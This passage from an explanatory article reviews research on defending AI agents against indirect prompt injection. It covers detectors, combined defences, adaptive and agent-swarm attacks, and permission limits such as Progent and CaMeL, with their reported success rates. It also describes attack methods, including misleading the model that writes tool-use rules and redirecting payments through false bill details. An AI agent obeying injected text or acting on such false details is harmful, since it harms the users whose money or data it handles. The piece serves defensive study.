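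Failed attempts also help the defender, because each correct alarm reveals an attack to study and may identify the account or website behind it. To avoid this, an attacker has to practise in private and hope that the attack also works on the real target.

Whether delaying an attacker is worth the false alarms depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. Forcing an attacker to make thirty extra tries may be enough to protect a shopping assistant from pranksters, but it won't protect a company's payment system from a criminal who can automate the search.

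Combining defences helps only if they don't fail on the same texts or weaken each other. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks got through even when they combined several detectors, but they give no success rate for this and say elsewhere that they tested each defence in isolation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found one pair of defences that conflicted, because a model retrained to resist injections reported fewer of them to the user. When asked to summarise emails and report anything suspicious, Llama 3.3 70B reported 89.8% of the injections and the retrained version reported 54.6%, though neither model obeyed any of them.

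Developers no longer claim that these layers solve the problem. Gavish writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive attacks from Gray Swan, though Anthropic has since replaced that model.

| Attempts | Reported success | Expected if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance |
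|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

After 100 attempts, more than a third of the attacks had still failed, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder than others. The figures therefore don't support Narisetty and colleagues' description of the chance of a successful attack as climbing towards certainty. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends stating the attempt budget with every success rate.

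Newer models are still vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which a group of AI agents share notes as they search for attack prompts. The strongest versions worked against even the most robust models tested. The attacker's requests were deliberately harmless, so that a model couldn't pass simply by recognising a dangerous action. The attacks worked less well when the group used weaker models, so progress in AI may help attackers as well as defenders.

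### Limits on what the agent may do

A developer can also limit the damage a hijacked agent can do by restricting its actions. In the calendar example, the agent could not send the email the attacker wants if the developer withheld the mail tool during the user's task.

Progent, one such system, checks every tool call against a set of rules. Its developers report that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL goes further by making its plan from the user's request and keeping that plan separate from the untrusted data the agent reads later. It completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without it, and no injection of the kinds it covers succeeded.

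*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that a simple rule of this kind makes an agent secure relative to a reference system, for any plan. Under the rule, the software permanently removes every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof covers only information leaks, and it assumes that each injection causes a single call and that the model follows injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The rule also greatly restricts the agent, which can't read an email and then answer it.

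Few studies test permission limits against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because, in most of the scenarios they had chosen, the agent's plan doesn't depend on what it reads, so the attacks were bound to fail. They add that such systems suit only some tasks.

In a small test that has not been peer-reviewed, Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent. Its rules are fixed code, but a language model writes and updates them, so the researchers wrote an attack meant to mislead that model. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B.

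| | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think that its softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They used one hand-written template and did not search for a stronger one. Attacks on the office tasks never succeeded even without Progent, so the comparison depends on the banking and Slack tasks. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed the field, tested eight defences and found none that combined strong security, high usefulness and low delay.

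Permission limits also don't cover everything a detector tries to catch. An injection that makes the agent write a misleading summary needs no forbidden tool. Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them. An attacker may also be able to succeed using only permitted actions. An agent asked to pay a bill needs permission to make a payment, and false account details in the bill could send the money to the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues did not test attacks limited to permitted actions, and they name such a test as the next experiment.
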